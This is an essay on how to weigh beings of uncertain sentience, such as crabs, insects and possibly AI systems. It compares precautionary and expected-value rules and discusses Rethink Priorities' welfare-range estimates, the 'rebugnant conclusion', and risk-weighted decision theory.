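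Another reason is that our estimates may be biased. In *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2025) argues that decision-makers have repeatedly neglected serious risks because they were overconfident that sentience was absent. He told 80,000 Hours that in 1994, when there was barely a science of consciousness, an expert taskforce stated with great confidence that patients in a vegetative state could feel no pain. People who profit from treating animals as insentient also have a motive to underestimate p. But as Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong note, we can correct for this bias by correcting the probability. If our estimates tend to be ten times too low, we should multiply them by ten rather than treat every candidate as certainly sentient.

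A person might also care more about avoiding the worst outcomes than expected value allows, and formal theories of risk aversion make that attitude precise. The most common argument for precaution, however, is based on how bad it would be to treat a sentient being as non-sentient, compared with the reverse mistake.

### Which mistake is worse?

Birch argues that false negatives about sentience are often more serious than false positives. If we treat a sentient being as if it felt nothing, we tend to do terrible things to it. Treating a non-sentient being as sentient may waste time and money, but this harm is often smaller and easier to control.

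Danaher, in *Moral Uncertainty and Our Relationships with Unknown Minds*, sets out the general form of this argument. Applied to a cook who can either boil a crab alive or stun it first, it runs as follows:

1. The cook doesn't know whether the crab is sentient.
2. If it is, boiling it alive is clearly wrong and stunning it first is acceptable.
3. If it isn't, both are acceptable, and boiling it alive has little or no extra benefit.
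4. The cook ought to minimise expected moral costs.
5. So the cook ought to stun the crab.

The argument is convincing, but only because the third premise is true of crabs and stunning. It would be false of an experiment on fruit flies that might lead to a treatment for a human disease. The argument also doesn't support giving the crab full weight, because the fourth premise is about expected harm. If a false negative is 50 times as bad as the burden of the precaution, the precaution is worth taking when p is above 2%. At 1%, the expected harm of ignoring the being is half the burden of protecting it. The greater seriousness of false negatives is a good reason for a low bar, but how low depends on how much more serious they are.

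Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong doubt that false negatives are worse in general. Birch claims that the harms of false positives are "often" less serious, but they could still be more serious in many other cases. To show a general tendency, we would need to know how frequent and how severe each kind of mistake is, which depends on the disputed science. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong imagine a runaway trolley that will either kill your neighbour or destroy a colony of ten million ants. Even if we knew that ants were sentient, it wouldn't follow that losing the colony was worse. The cautious choice might be to save the neighbour until there is better evidence of what ants can feel, or it might be to save the ants.

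Żuradzki (2021), in *Against the Precautionary Approach to Moral Status*, criticises ethicists for considering only one kind of mistake. He discusses research on substitutes for living human brains, such as organoids and animals with some human brain cells. A regulator can permit the research or ban it, and the substitutes either have a high moral status or don't:

| | High moral status | No high moral status |
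|---|---|---|
| **Research permitted** | Serious harm to the substitutes, expected benefits to society | No harm, expected benefits to society |
| **Research banned** | No harm, no benefits | No harm, no benefits |

A ban deprives society of the benefits of the research whether or not the regulator is right about moral status. Żuradzki argues that people who favour a ban because of a very slight chance of under-attribution must explain why that mistake matters so much more than over-attribution. He mentions but sets aside a third option, permitting the research with restrictions. Most of Birch's proposals are of this third kind, so Żuradzki's objection is much stronger against bans than against pain relief or ethical review.

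Danaher goes further and argues that for artificial beings, over-inclusion may be the worse mistake. Time, attention and money spent on machines that feel nothing are no longer available for people who need them. He also doubts the hope that caring about machines would make us more compassionate in general. He cites a study in which Joshua Rottman and his colleagues had about 1,000 Americans place people, animals and parts of nature within circles of moral concern. About a third put animals and nature ahead of marginalised or stigmatised humans. These participants showed as much total concern as the others, as if their concern for animals and nature had come at the expense of those humans.

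This is weak evidence about machines. The sample was not representative, as Rottman has stressed, and the study didn't ask about artificial beings. It also recorded where people placed others in a diagram, and someone who ranks a rainforest above a stranger may still give more money to strangers than her neighbour does. Danaher calls the result suggestive and says it needs replication. His argument also assumes that we would give machines a status close to that of humans, including a right to exist. He accepts that it is much less persuasive if we give them only a little consideration.

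He adds that we could avoid false negatives by not creating machines that might have moral status. This solution doesn't apply to crabs, which exist whatever we decide. Not creating the machines is itself a demanding precaution, since developers would have to give up whatever the machines could do. Danaher doubts we have enough control over technology to prevent all of them from being built, but thinks even reducing their number would help.

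Caution can also support leaving people alone. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong describe a type of fishing that may cause fish pain. If we most want to avoid hurting fish, caution favors forbidding it. If we most want to avoid harming the people who catch, sell and eat the fish, and restricting their freedom, caution favors allowing it until there is strong evidence of pain. They find the second kind of caution in John Stuart Mill, who thought that society may restrict a person's freedom only to prevent harm to others. Mill saw that this principle would protect very little freedom if speculative harms counted, because Catholics, for example, could demand a ban on other forms of worship that supposedly harm them. He therefore put the burden of proof on those who want a restriction, while Birch puts it on those who want to do something risky.

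Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong see no reason why either kind of caution should always win. This seems right, but the comparison with worship weakens the case for some precautions much more than for others. Experiments provide evidence that crabs feel pain, so the possible pain of a boiled crab is not speculative in the same way as the harm a Mass-goer suffers from a Protestant hymn. A cook who must stun a crab also loses very little freedom. The case for Mill's kind of caution is much stronger when the evidence is weak and the restriction would end someone's livelihood.

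### Caution as a character trait

*A Virtue of Precaution Regarding the Moral Status of Animals* offers a way to be cautious without first deciding which mistake is worse. Since Knutsson and Munthe find burdensome precautions hard to justify when sentience is uncertain, they suggest we also ask what kind of person to be. If there are serious scientific reasons to think an animal can suffer, a morally decent person would be disposed to notice it and consider its possible interests. There are such reasons for fish and some invertebrates, so a decent person would pay attention to these animals in situations that affect them, which are common.

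One example is the entomologist Jeffrey Lockwood, who insisted that his students anaesthetise insects before potentially painful experiments. This took a few extra minutes. Lockwood thought it might spare the insects pain, and also that students learn compassion by practising it, just as they learn dissection.

This approach applies even where nobody can say which action is right. Knutsson and Munthe leave open whether a decent person would avoid walking in the forest for fear of stepping on small animals. They claim only that the risk of stepping on them would affect how she decides. They admit that their approach gives less specific guidance than a rule about actions, and offer it as an addition to such rules.

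But the virtue rules out very little. A person can notice the crab, consider its interests and boil it anyway. Two equally attentive people would still disagree about the cricket farm if one gave the crickets the weight of a million people and the other gave them the weight of 20,000. Birch's second principle has a similar weakness. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong observe that people can easily consider a question and then reject the obvious answer for bad reasons, so they read the principle as also requiring us to consider the question responsibly and act on what we conclude.

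### Saving 101 unlikely candidates or 100 likely ones

Suppose a rescuer can save only one of two groups. Any member of either group would, if sentient, have the same capacity for welfare as a human. The first group has 101 members, each with a 1% chance of being sentient, and the second has 100 members, each with a 90% chance. If the threshold for treating a being as sentient is 1% or lower, both groups count.

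| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 101 | 100 |
| Chance that each is sentient | 1% | 90% |
| Precautionary weight | 101 | 100 |
| Expected number of sentient beings | 1.01 | 90 |

The precautionary rule requires the rescuer to save the first group, although the second is expected to contain about 89 times as many sentient beings.

Suppose that each group contains only one kind of being, so that its members are either all sentient or all not, and that whether one kind is sentient is independent of whether the other is. There is then an 89.1% chance that only the second group is sentient, in which case the rescuer saves 101 things that feel nothing and lets 100 sentient beings die. There is a 0.9% chance that both groups are sentient, in which case she saves one more sentient being than if she had chosen the second group. There is only a 0.1% chance that the first group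 alone is sentient, in which case she saves 101 sentient beings instead of none.

The precautionary rule would also require someone to save two machines that each have a 1% chance of being sentient instead of one human, if each machine, were it sentient, would have a human's capacity for welfare. Few people who consider themselves cautious would accept this.

A defender could reply that the precautionary rule is meant for deciding whether to give up money or convenience to protect a being, not for choosing between possible victims. When both groups might be sentient, leaving either to die risks a false negative. We could then use probabilities to choose between the groups and give possibly sentient beings full weight in all other decisions. This gives the right answer here, but the restriction is hard to maintain because money and convenience are rarely all that is at stake. A government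 that spends money protecting crickets could have spent it on hospitals or chickens, so most decisions about precautions are also choices between possible victims.

Birch's version avoids the problem because it doesn't assign full weight to sentience candidates. Both groups may be candidates, but this means only that the rescuer would be negligent to ignore either. She must then decide what response would be proportionate, and the framework doesn't require her to save the larger group. Proportionality also prevents excessive restrictions in more ordinary cases. A cricket farm may have to improve its methods but not close, and a laboratory can continue its organoid research with ethical review.

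But the framework doesn't require her to save the second group either. She can justify saving it only by letting the difference between 1% and 90% affect what is proportionate, which means weighing the groups by something close to expected value. If she instead treats all sentience candidates alike, she has no reason to prefer the second group, and the first group's extra member becomes a reason to save the first. The PARC tests don't settle how much probability should matter, because two people can agree that a precaution must be adequate and reasonably necessary and still disagree about how much protection a 1% chance deserves.

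Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong conclude that Birch's standards of proportionality are "undertheorized", although the practical effect of his principles depends on them. Enormous numbers of insects and other animals die in London every year, and no ordinary panel of citizens would consider it proportionate to raze the city to prevent this. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong ask why not, given that animals there outnumber people by several orders of magnitude. Birch could answer that razing London would violate its residents' rights and so fail the test of permissibility in principle. That is a good answer if people have rights that insects lack, but his framework principles don't include that claim.

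Precautions could instead become stronger as the evidence does. Mikeda proposes such a scheme for AI systems. If there is some evidence that a system can have good or bad experiences, its developers should avoid needlessly triggering signals that might be unpleasant for it. With stronger evidence, they should monitor its welfare and actively minimise potentially unpleasant states. With the strongest evidence, they would need a strong justification for any use that harms its welfare. Within each level, the weight of the system's welfare also increases with the evidence. Under such a scheme, a being with a 90% chance of sentience would receive much more protection than one with a 1% chance, and the rescuer could save the second group. But like any gradual version of the precautionary rule, it would no longer give every being above the threshold its full weight.

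Such fine distinctions are hard to write into legislation. Klein (2017), in *Precaution, proportionality and proper commitments*, expects laws based on the precautionary principle to be coarser than we would like. The British Act fits that expectation, since it covers a well-studied shore crab in exactly the same terms as a prawn that nobody has ever tested.

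## Weighting by probability: the expected-value rule

Under the expected-value rule, the well-studied shore crab and the untested prawn get different weights. Suppose we give the crab a 60% chance of being sentient and the prawn a 20% chance, and assume that either animal, if sentient, would have a welfare capacity of 0.02. Each animal's weight is its probability of sentience times its welfare capacity (p × w), which gives 0.012 for the crab and 0.004 for the prawn.

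Weights like these let us choose between options that affect different animals. Say a charity can spare either 1,000 chickens or 20,000 crabs a day of severe pain. If chickens have a 90% chance of being sentient and a welfare capacity of 0.3, the totals are:

- the chickens: 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 270
- the crabs: 20,000 × 0.6 × 0.02 = 240

Under the expected-value rule, the charity should help the chickens. The precautionary rule leaves out the probabilities, so the totals become 300 for the chickens and 400 for the crabs, and the charity should help the crabs instead.

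The expected-value rule also takes account of evidence that makes no difference under the precautionary rule. If a new study raises the prawn's chance of sentience from 20% to 40%, its expected weight doubles, but its precautionary weight stays the same because the prawn already counted. Expected weight rises gradually with the probability of sentience, without the large jump that the precautionary rule produces at a threshold.

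The rule also has the advantage of taking both kinds of mistake into account. Sebo argues in *Moral Circle Explosion* that treating someone as an object is worse than treating an object as someone, but that the second mistake is still bad because it can lead us to put objects ahead of subjects. He would consider every being with a non-negligible chance of mattering and, other things being equal, give priority to the likelier ones, as the expected-value rule with a low threshold does.

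### Estimating welfare capacity

Funders of animal charities need to compare harms across species. *A theoretical approach to improving interspecies welfare comparisons* gives the example of whether docking a pig's tail is worse for the pig than trimming a chicken's beak is for the chicken. A probability of sentience is not enough to answer this, because pigs and chickens might both be sentient and still differ in how intensely they can suffer.

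Rethink Priorities tried to estimate these differences in its Moral Weight Project, which ran from May 2021 to February 2023. The project estimated each animal's welfare range as a fraction of the human range. A welfare range is the difference between the best and worst states an animal can be in at any one time. Nobody can measure the intensity of an animal's pain directly, so the team looked for traits that might be correlated with it.

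The team assumed hedonism, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life go well or badly. It then asked what such experiences evolved to do. On one theory, they inform an animal that something is good or bad in a way that moves it to act. On others, they give it a common scale for comparing options, or help it learn. All these theories suggest that animals with more complex thinking, decisions or emotions might have a wider range of feeling.

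Rethink Priorities searched the scientific literature on 11 farmed species for over 100 traits that could indicate such complexity. One is reversal learning, in which an animal stops making a response that used to earn a reward and switches to another. The team used several models to turn the findings into numbers, then combined the models in a simulation. It also adjusted for the possibility that some animals have more experience per second than humans do, based on how fast a light must flicker before it looks steady to the animal. Finally, it adjusted each result for the probability that the animal is sentient.

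The table shows the resulting estimates for ten of the species, rounded, with the human range set at 1. The team thinks there is a 5% chance that the true figure is below the low estimate and a 5% chance that it is above the high one.

| Animal | Median | Low to high estimate (5th to 95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.52 | 0.005 to 1.03 |
| Chickens | 0.33 | 0.002 to 0.87 |
| Octopuses | 0.21 | 0.004 to 1.47 |
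| Carp | 0.09 | 0 to 0.57 |
| Bees | 0.07 | 0 to 0.46 |
| Salmon | 0.06 | 0 to 0.51 |
| Shrimps | 0.03 | 0 to 1.15 |
| Crabs | 0.02 | 0 to 0.41 |
| Black soldier flies | 0.013 | 0 to 0.20 |
| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0 to 0.07 |

Every figure in the table already includes the probability of sentience. It corresponds to p × w, so multiplying it by p would count the same doubt twice. For example, an animal with a welfare range of 0.1 and a 30% chance of being sentient has an adjusted figure of 0.03. Multiplying by 30% again would wrongly reduce it to 0.009. The precautionary rule needs w without any discount for doubt, so the adjusted figures are unsuitable for it.

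The medians can also mislead, because an expected value is an average. Most lottery tickets win nothing, but the average payout is above zero because a few win a lot. The shrimp estimates similarly include a small chance of a very high value. *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, the project's technical note, gives shrimps a median of 0.029 but an average of 0.19. For chickens, both are about 0.33. One chicken therefore equals about 11 shrimps by the medians, but fewer than two by the averages, which the expected-value rule requires.

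A welfare range describes how intense an animal's feelings can be at one moment, so a range of 0.33 doesn't mean that three chickens are worth one person. To compare whole lives, Rethink Priorities multiplies the range by the lifespan. An animal with half the human range and a lifespan of 10 years has one sixteenth of the lifetime capacity for welfare of a human who lives for 80. This lifetime figure applies when deciding which lives to create, while the range is more useful for deciding whose suffering to relieve.

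Rethink Priorities gives an example of the second kind of decision. Assume that a chicken's range is a tenth of a human's, and that good and bad feelings take up equal halves of it. Hens in cages are on average half as badly off as a hen can be, and hens in cage-free barns a quarter as badly off. Moving a hen out of a cage for a year then gains a quarter of the bad half of her range, which is worth

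0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025

of a year of healthy human life, or about nine days. Moving 40 hens for a year does as much good as giving one person an extra healthy year.

### How far to trust the estimates

Rethink Priorities calls its figures placeholders. The project's results appeared in 2024 in *Weighing Animal Welfare*, a book edited by Bob Fischer, which describes them as "tentative, proof-of-concept". The book gives higher figures than the table for several animals, including shrimps and black soldier flies, although Fischer reports in *New Open Access Book* that the basic method is the same. He stands by the main finding that many farmed animals can probably have pains not much less intense than the worst human ones.

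The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can check the estimates, because no experiment reveals how intense a crab's pain is compared with a person's. Rethink Priorities accepts that it has no independent way to test its figures and gives this as a reason to include many traits instead of picking a few. However, including more traits helps only if most of them are related to how intensely an animal feels. Reversal learning, for example, might make an animal more adaptable without making its pain any worse.

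The models mostly record a trait as present or absent, even though many traits come in degrees. This may make animals look more similar than they are. If a model gave each of 100 traits equal weight, an animal with only one of them would still get 1% of the human score. Such a model could never give an insect a millionth of the human range, even if that were the correct figure. The project also included a model based on the number of neurons, which gives much lower figures. Removing that model raises the 5th-percentile estimate for pigs in the table from 0.005 to 0.20.

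The studies are another source of error. Rethink Priorities' *The Welfare Range Table* summarises the research on each trait, which has many gaps, especially for invertebrates and for traits to do with emotion. Few studies show that an animal lacks a trait. A critic might say that this inflates the estimates, because scientists have looked mainly for traits they expected to find. Rethink Priorities considers this a good objection, and thinks it might justify cutting the figures by 25% to 50%, but not by 90%. It also points out that it treated missing data as evidence against sentience and for larger differences from humans, which lowers the figures for little-studied animals.

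Rethink Priorities finds some of its own results implausible, such as bees ranking above salmon. It left the figures unchanged because it had no principled way to adjust them, and because people may underrate bees for being invertebrates.

Someone who rejects hedonism, and thinks that knowledge or friendship also makes a life better, will give animals less weight. But Rethink Priorities estimates that this would reduce the figures by at most about two thirds, because pleasure and pain matter on almost any theory of welfare.

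The estimates give good reason to doubt anyone who is sure that a chicken's worst pain is trivial, but they are much less useful for close decisions. Rethink Priorities is only 60% confident that the invertebrates it studied, if sentient, have welfare ranges within a factor of 100 of those of the vertebrates. An error of that size would be far more than enough to reverse the comparison between the chickens and the crabs.

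### Two reasons for a low weight

An animal can have a low expected weight because it is unlikely to be sentient or because it would not feel much if it were. For example, one animal might have a 90% chance of being sentient and a welfare capacity of 0.1, and another a 30% chance and a capacity of 0.3. Both have an expected weight of 0.09, so the rule treats them alike. If scientists proved that both are sentient, the first would rise only to 0.1, while the second would rise to 0.3.

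The ranking this rule produces is therefore provisional. If an animal ranks low because p is low, one good experiment might raise its rank, but if it ranks low because w is low, it would stay there even if everyone agreed that it was sentient. Anyone who publishes a ranking should give p and w separately, since their product doesn't show which of them made a rank low.

Bias can also distort both numbers. Sebo warns that our intuitions about who matters come from a human perspective, so we are likely to overvalue features that humans have and undervalue those we lack. People have used similar judgements to draw lines by race, sex and ability. If bias makes us underestimate an animal's chance of sentience and its welfare capacity by a factor of three each, its weight will be a ninth of what it should be. The resulting ranking may look like neutral arithmetic and so help to justify treating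 the animal badly.

The figures for fish show how this could happen without any ill will. Carp and salmon rank well below pigs and chickens in the table, but Rethink Priorities suspects that this is largely due to a lack of research on fish. Fish have been studied less because people have been less interested in them, and their low rank could then discourage people from funding more research.

### Should some beings rank above others?

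Even with perfect estimates, philosophers would disagree about how to use them. Singer would weigh an elephant and a mouse by their capacity for welfare alone, while Kagan would also multiply by moral status. Suppose the elephant has ten times the mouse's capacity. On Singer's view, the greatest harm the elephant could suffer is as bad as the greatest harm to ten mice. If moral status also rose in proportion to capacity, which is only one possible version of Kagan's view, the harm to the elephant would be as bad as the greatest harm to a hundred mice.

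Sebo describes Kagan's view as a kind of double counting, because the elephant's greater capacity strengthens its claim twice. A defender of Kagan can reply that how much an individual suffers is separate from how much its suffering matters. But it is hard to see why an hour of the same pain should matter more in an elephant, apart from effects on the rest of its life that Singer would already count.

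Valadez, in *Problems with Sentientist Politics*, defends levels of moral status in a different way. He argues against the political theorist Alasdair Cochrane, who holds that all sentient animals have equal moral worth. Valadez argues that sentience is not a single capacity that all these animals share. Every sentient animal is probably aware of its own body, but only some are aware of their place in a group or of their own thoughts. In one experiment, a dolphin named Natua got food for telling high sounds from low ones. When the sounds became hard to tell apart, he used a button to skip to the next trial, apparently because he knew he was unsure. Chimpanzees abused in childhood can suffer lifelong trauma, which is probably impossible for a frog.

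Valadez bases his levels on vulnerability and developmental needs, and denies that they reflect greater worth. This makes his view closer to Singer's than it first appears. If confinement harms a chimpanzee more than a frog, equal consideration of their interests already requires us to do more to keep the chimpanzee out of a cage. His examples are good evidence that w varies widely between species, but they don't show that we need another factor for status.

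Other philosophers reject the differences in w. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews (2024) calls the prevailing view the Difference View, on which species with greater cognitive or emotional abilities have a greater capacity for welfare. Tatjana Višak challenges it in *Capacity for Welfare Across Species*. If all sentient beings had the same capacity, w would always be 1 and expected weight would depend only on p. An ant with a 10% chance of being sentient would then count a tenth as much as a person. This would remove one source of hierarchy between species, but it would give small animals very large weight.

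Christine Korsgaard objects to the comparison itself, arguing in *Fellow Creatures* (2018) that anything good is good for some creature, so there is no neutral standpoint from which a person's good is more important than an ant's. If she is right, w has no meaning across species, and the expected-value rule has nothing to multiply the probability by. We would no longer have to say that humans rank above ants, or that enough ants rank above humans. But we would also have no measure for choosing between relieving severe pain in an elephant and mild discomfort in a mouse. Most people are sure that the elephant should come first, which suggests that at least rough comparisons make sense.

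### Discounted because we don't know

Suppose lobsters are sentient, but our evidence supports only a 20% probability that they are. The expected-value rule then gives each lobster a fifth of the weight it would have if we knew they were sentient. This seems unfair, because our uncertainty doesn't make the lobster's pain any less bad and isn't the lobster's fault.

The usual reply is that we discount ordinary risks in the same way. Suppose two houses have collapsed and a rescue team has time to search only one. There is a 90% chance that someone is in the first house and a 20% chance for the second, so the team should search the first. If a woman turns out to be in the second house, she dies because the team didn't know she was there, but nobody would conclude that by acting on the lower probability the team treated her life as worth less.

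This reply is convincing for a single decision, but over many decisions lobsters are worse off than the woman. A policy of searching the likelier house gives everyone the best chance of rescue, because nobody knows in advance which house they will be in. If lobsters are sentient, they are always in the position of someone in the less likely house, because the rule discounts every lobster's interests in every decision until the evidence improves.

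Giving lobsters full weight wouldn't make things fair for everyone, since the money for protecting them might otherwise have helped chickens, which are much more likely to be sentient. A better response is to reduce our ignorance, and the expected-value rule can tell us when this is worth paying for. Say that a reform to lobster fishing would cost 5 units and prevent 20 units of suffering if lobsters are sentient. With p at 20%, the expected benefit is only 4 units, so the reform isn't worthwhile. Now suppose that a study costing 1 unit would settle whether lobsters are sentient. There is a 20% chance that it would lead to the reform, with a gain of 15 units after costs, so the study is worth

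0.2 × 15 − 1 = 2 units.

We should therefore pay for the study even though we shouldn't yet pay for the reform.

### Ants instead of people

Weighting by probability usually gives an individual insect far less weight than an individual person. But because the rule adds up the weights of individuals, the total for an insect population can exceed the total for a human one.

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a version of this problem that involves only humans. It starts with a million people who each have a million units of pleasure. A world with two million people, each with 999,999 units, seems better, because almost nobody is noticeably worse off and there is nearly twice as much total pleasure. We can keep doubling the population and taking one unit from each person until everyone has just one unit, but there are so many people that the total is greater than ever. By the same reasoning,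 this last world is the best, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion.

In *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, Sebo (2023) replaces the barely happy people with insects. If we have to choose between creating a population of humans and a population of ants with more total pleasure, classical utilitarianism requires us to create the ants, all else equal. For instance, 10 billion people with 100 units of pleasure each have a trillion units in total, while a quintillion ants with a hundred-thousandth of a unit each have 10 trillion.

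Sebo considers several parts of utilitarianism that one could give up to avoid this:

- Hedonism: if welfare is more than pleasure and pain, human and ant welfare may not be comparable. Sebo cites Korsgaard for this reply.
- Totalism: we could deny that the world with the most pleasure in total is the best.
- Maximisation: we could accept that the world of ants is better but deny that we have to bring it about.

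He thinks it is better to accept the conclusion than to give up some or all of these. He argues that every moral theory has implications that seem implausible, and that we should expect self-interest, bias in favour of our own species and a poor grasp of large numbers to make this one seem implausible even if it is correct. These biases are a reason to trust our reaction less, but not to think the conclusion is true, since we would have them even if it were false.

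Sebo thinks that, in practice, humans will probably not have to prioritize creating insects any time soon. One reason is that we don't know how to ensure that insects' lives are good. Many insects have huge numbers of offspring, most of which die young, so a larger population might contain more suffering than pleasure. Another reason, which he also gives when discussing microbes, is that humans must survive to create enormous happy populations later. Sebo admits that this avoids one surprising conclusion by relying on another, and thinks that these populations could consist largely of artificial minds.

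He also doubts that anyone will face a pure choice between people and ants, since all realistic options involve mixed populations. But policies can change the mixture. Warmer climates tend to favour smaller animals, so climate change might produce a world with more small animals and fewer large ones. If the small animals have more expected welfare in total, how good or bad a utilitarian should consider the effects of climate change during that period depends mainly on whether the small animals' lives are good or bad.

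The rebugnant conclusion is about which beings to create. Someone can avoid it by denying that we have any reason to create happy beings, human or otherwise. That reply doesn't apply to insects that are already alive.

### Ten quintillion insects

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong start from two claims. The first is that the moral concern we owe a being is proportional to its capacity for good and bad experiences, which classical utilitarians and many others accept. The second is that many insects have at least a millionth of the average human's capacity, which they consider a reasonable scientific view. There are about 10<sup>19</sup> insects, so together they have the weight of

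10<sup>19</sup> × 10<sup>−6</sup> = 10<sup>13</sup>

humans. That is ten trillion, about 1,200 times the number of people alive. The welfare of insects might then be our highest ethical priority.

This calculation assumes that insects are sentient. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong also give a version with a 10% chance that they are, which reduces the total to a trillion human equivalents. They imagine a citizens' panel with seats in proportion to these weights, where insects would get about a hundred representatives for every human one.

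One in a million is a low figure for insects. An insect with 200,000 neurons has about two millionths as many as a human. Rethink Priorities' median estimate for black soldier flies, which already includes the probability of sentience, is 13,000 times as high as one in a million.

A large total matters for our decisions only in so far as our actions affect insects and we know how to help them. Sebo cites an estimate that humans kill quadrillions of insects a year with insecticides. At a millionth of a human's capacity and a 10% chance of sentience, a quadrillion insects count for as much as 100 million people. If a new insecticide killed them just as quickly but without pain, using it would do as much good as making 100 million comparably painful human deaths painless every year. Many people could accept that as a reason to develop better insecticides, but it is much harder to accept as a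 reason to fund them with money taken from hospitals.

### Lower estimates

One way to avoid this result is to give each insect less weight. The table shows the total weight of 10<sup>19</sup> insects for several welfare capacities. For comparison, there are a little over 8 billion people.

| Welfare capacity of one insect | Total if insects are certainly sentient | Total with a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
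| One hundredth | 100 quadrillion | 10 quadrillion |
| One millionth | 10 trillion | 1 trillion |
| One billionth | 10 billion | 1 billion |
| One trillionth | 10 million | 1 million |

If insects have a 10% chance of being sentient, humans outweigh them only if an insect's capacity for feeling is less than about one 120-millionth of a human's. That is hundreds of times smaller than the ratio of their neuron counts suggests. It is possible, because nobody knows how feeling depends on brain size, but it would be odd to be confident of it.

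Lowering the probability of sentience doesn't do much to avoid this result either. If an insect has one millionth of a human's capacity for welfare, insects outweigh humanity unless their chance of being sentient is below about one in 1,200. Anyone who accepts that capacity and counts insects because they meet Sebo and Long's threshold of one in a thousand must therefore give them more total weight than humanity.

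Kagan's extra factor for status makes a larger difference. If an insect has a millionth of a human's capacity and a millionth of a human's status, it counts a trillionth as much as a person, and all insects together count as much as 10 million people. But if each factor is one hundredth, all insects together count as much as a quadrillion people. Adding degrees of status therefore preserves human priority only if insects' capacity is already very small.

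### Limits on adding up

We could also deny that small harms always add up to a large one. Most people would not let a stranger die to cure mild headaches, no matter how many. If an insect's worst agony is only a millionth as bad as a human's, we might treat it like a headache and say that no number of insects can outweigh a human life.

This reply avoids the reversal however many insects there are, but its defenders must explain which harms are too small to add together. An ant's death may be a tiny loss to a human observer, but the ant loses its whole life. Whether the ant's interest is comparable to a person's depends on whether we measure that interest on a human scale or by how much of the ant's own good is at stake.

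The animals between humans and insects also cause a problem. Chickens, bees, black soldier flies and silkworms have median figures of 0.33, 0.07, 0.013 and 0.002. Starting from 1 for humans, each figure is less than seven times the next. If ten chickens can outweigh one human, ten bees one chicken, ten flies one bee and ten silkworms one fly, then 10,000 silkworms outweigh a human. To avoid this conclusion, we have to either pick a step at which numbers no longer matter, even though the animals on either side of it are fairly similar, or deny that the comparisons combine in this way.

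### Rights that don't add up

Someone who believes in rights can say that a person has a right not to be killed, which no amount of insect welfare can override. On this view, we may not send a runaway trolley towards a man to save a colony of ants, however large.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong doubt that this protects human priority for long. If rights depend on sentience, insects may have them too. If rights depend on a capacity for conscious practical deliberation, many defenders of rights would agree that any being with at least a human's capacity has at least equal rights. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong think it reasonable to predict that some AI systems will have that capacity in the near future. They make a similar point about perfectionists, who value excellences such as rationality, sociality, emotional depth and artistic achievement. If having these excellences puts humans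 above ants, having more of them would put another being above humans, unless the only line that matters falls just below humans, which would be suspiciously convenient.

The argument is stronger against perfectionists than against believers in equal rights. If rights can't be added together across individuals, the rights of a billion AI systems with rights equal to ours would no more override one person's right to life than the rights of a billion humans do. Humans would no longer be special, but nobody could justifiably sacrifice them merely because they were outnumbered. A perfectionist who thinks that greater excellence brings greater moral importance can't offer humans this protection.

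However, a right not to be killed mainly limits what we may do to people. It doesn't settle how a government should divide its research budget, or whether a donor should pay for malaria nets or kinder insecticides. Helping one group instead of the other in these cases violates nobody's rights, so the totals can still favour insects. To avoid this, believers in rights would have to add that people have rights to aid, and that these too take priority over any number of insects.

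Sebo relies on more practical reasons for putting humans first. We have special bonds with some people, we often know better how to help them, and we have to look after ourselves to help anyone else. He also recommends policies that benefit both humans and animals, such as ending factory farming. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong reply that the human on the trolley track could be a stranger from another country, while the ants could be from your own garden. They also ask why Sebo assumes that humans should meet their own needs first if the interests of fish and insects vastly outweigh ours. His practical reasons may justify much of what we now spend on humans, but they could weaken as we learn how to help insects. Sebo accepts this, and thinks humans might have a duty to devote most of their resources to nonhumans if they become able to do so sustainably.

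## Aversion to risk and to unknown probabilities

Spending a hospital's money on kinder insecticides is a gamble that prevents a huge amount of pain if insects are sentient and none if they aren't. Under the expected-value rule, a gamble is worth its average result. But people often turn down gambles with their own money that are good on average, because they dislike the risk, and some philosophers think we may do the same with gambles on sentience.

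### Discounting the better outcome

The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility makes this kind of caution precise. A gamble with two possible outcomes gets the score

worse outcome + r(q) × (better outcome − worse outcome),

where q is the chance of the better outcome and r is a function that describes a person's attitude to risk. She is sure to get at least the worse outcome, so it counts in full. The improvement from worse to better counts only in part, because she may not get it. If r(q) = q, the score is simply the expected value. A risk-averse person has a function that makes r(q) smaller than q, and Buchak's working example is r(q) = q².

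Suppose you win $200 if a fair coin lands heads and lose $100 if it lands tails. The expected value is $50. With r(q) = q², the one-half chance of the better outcome counts as one quarter, so the score is

−100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25,

and you should turn the bet down. This is true even if every dollar is worth the same to you. With more than two outcomes, we start from the worst and work upwards, multiplying each improvement by r of the chance of doing at least that well.

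### One human or many insects

Say we can relieve either 1 unit of suffering in a human or 20 units in some insects, which have a 10% chance of being sentient. The expected-value rule favours the insects by 2 to 1.

One donor hates the thought of achieving nothing, so she applies Buchak's formula to the difference her gift makes. Helping the human makes a difference of 1 for certain. Helping the insects makes a difference of 20 if they are sentient and zero otherwise, which scores

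0 + 0.1² × 20 = 0.2.

She helps the human. A second donor wants above all to avoid a world with a lot of suffering in it, so he applies the formula to the suffering that remains after he has acted. If he helps the insects, the human's 1 unit remains either way, for a score of −1. If he helps the human, there is a 10% chance that 20 units remain and a 90% chance that none do, which scores

−20 + 0.9² × 20 = −3.8.

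He chooses to help the insects, by a wider margin than under the expected-value rule, where what remains would score −2 and −1.

The two donors are equally averse to risk, in the sense that they use the same function. But the first in effect treats a 10% chance of sentience as 1%, and the second treats it as 19% (−3.8 is 19% of −20). The table compares them with the two rules that ignore attitudes to risk.

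| Rule or attitude | A 10% chance of sentience counts as | The insects come first if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Precautionary rule | 100% | any threshold for counting at all |
| Aversion to bad states of the world | 19% | 2.5% |
| Expected-value rule | 10% | 5% |
| Aversion to making no difference | 1% | 22% |

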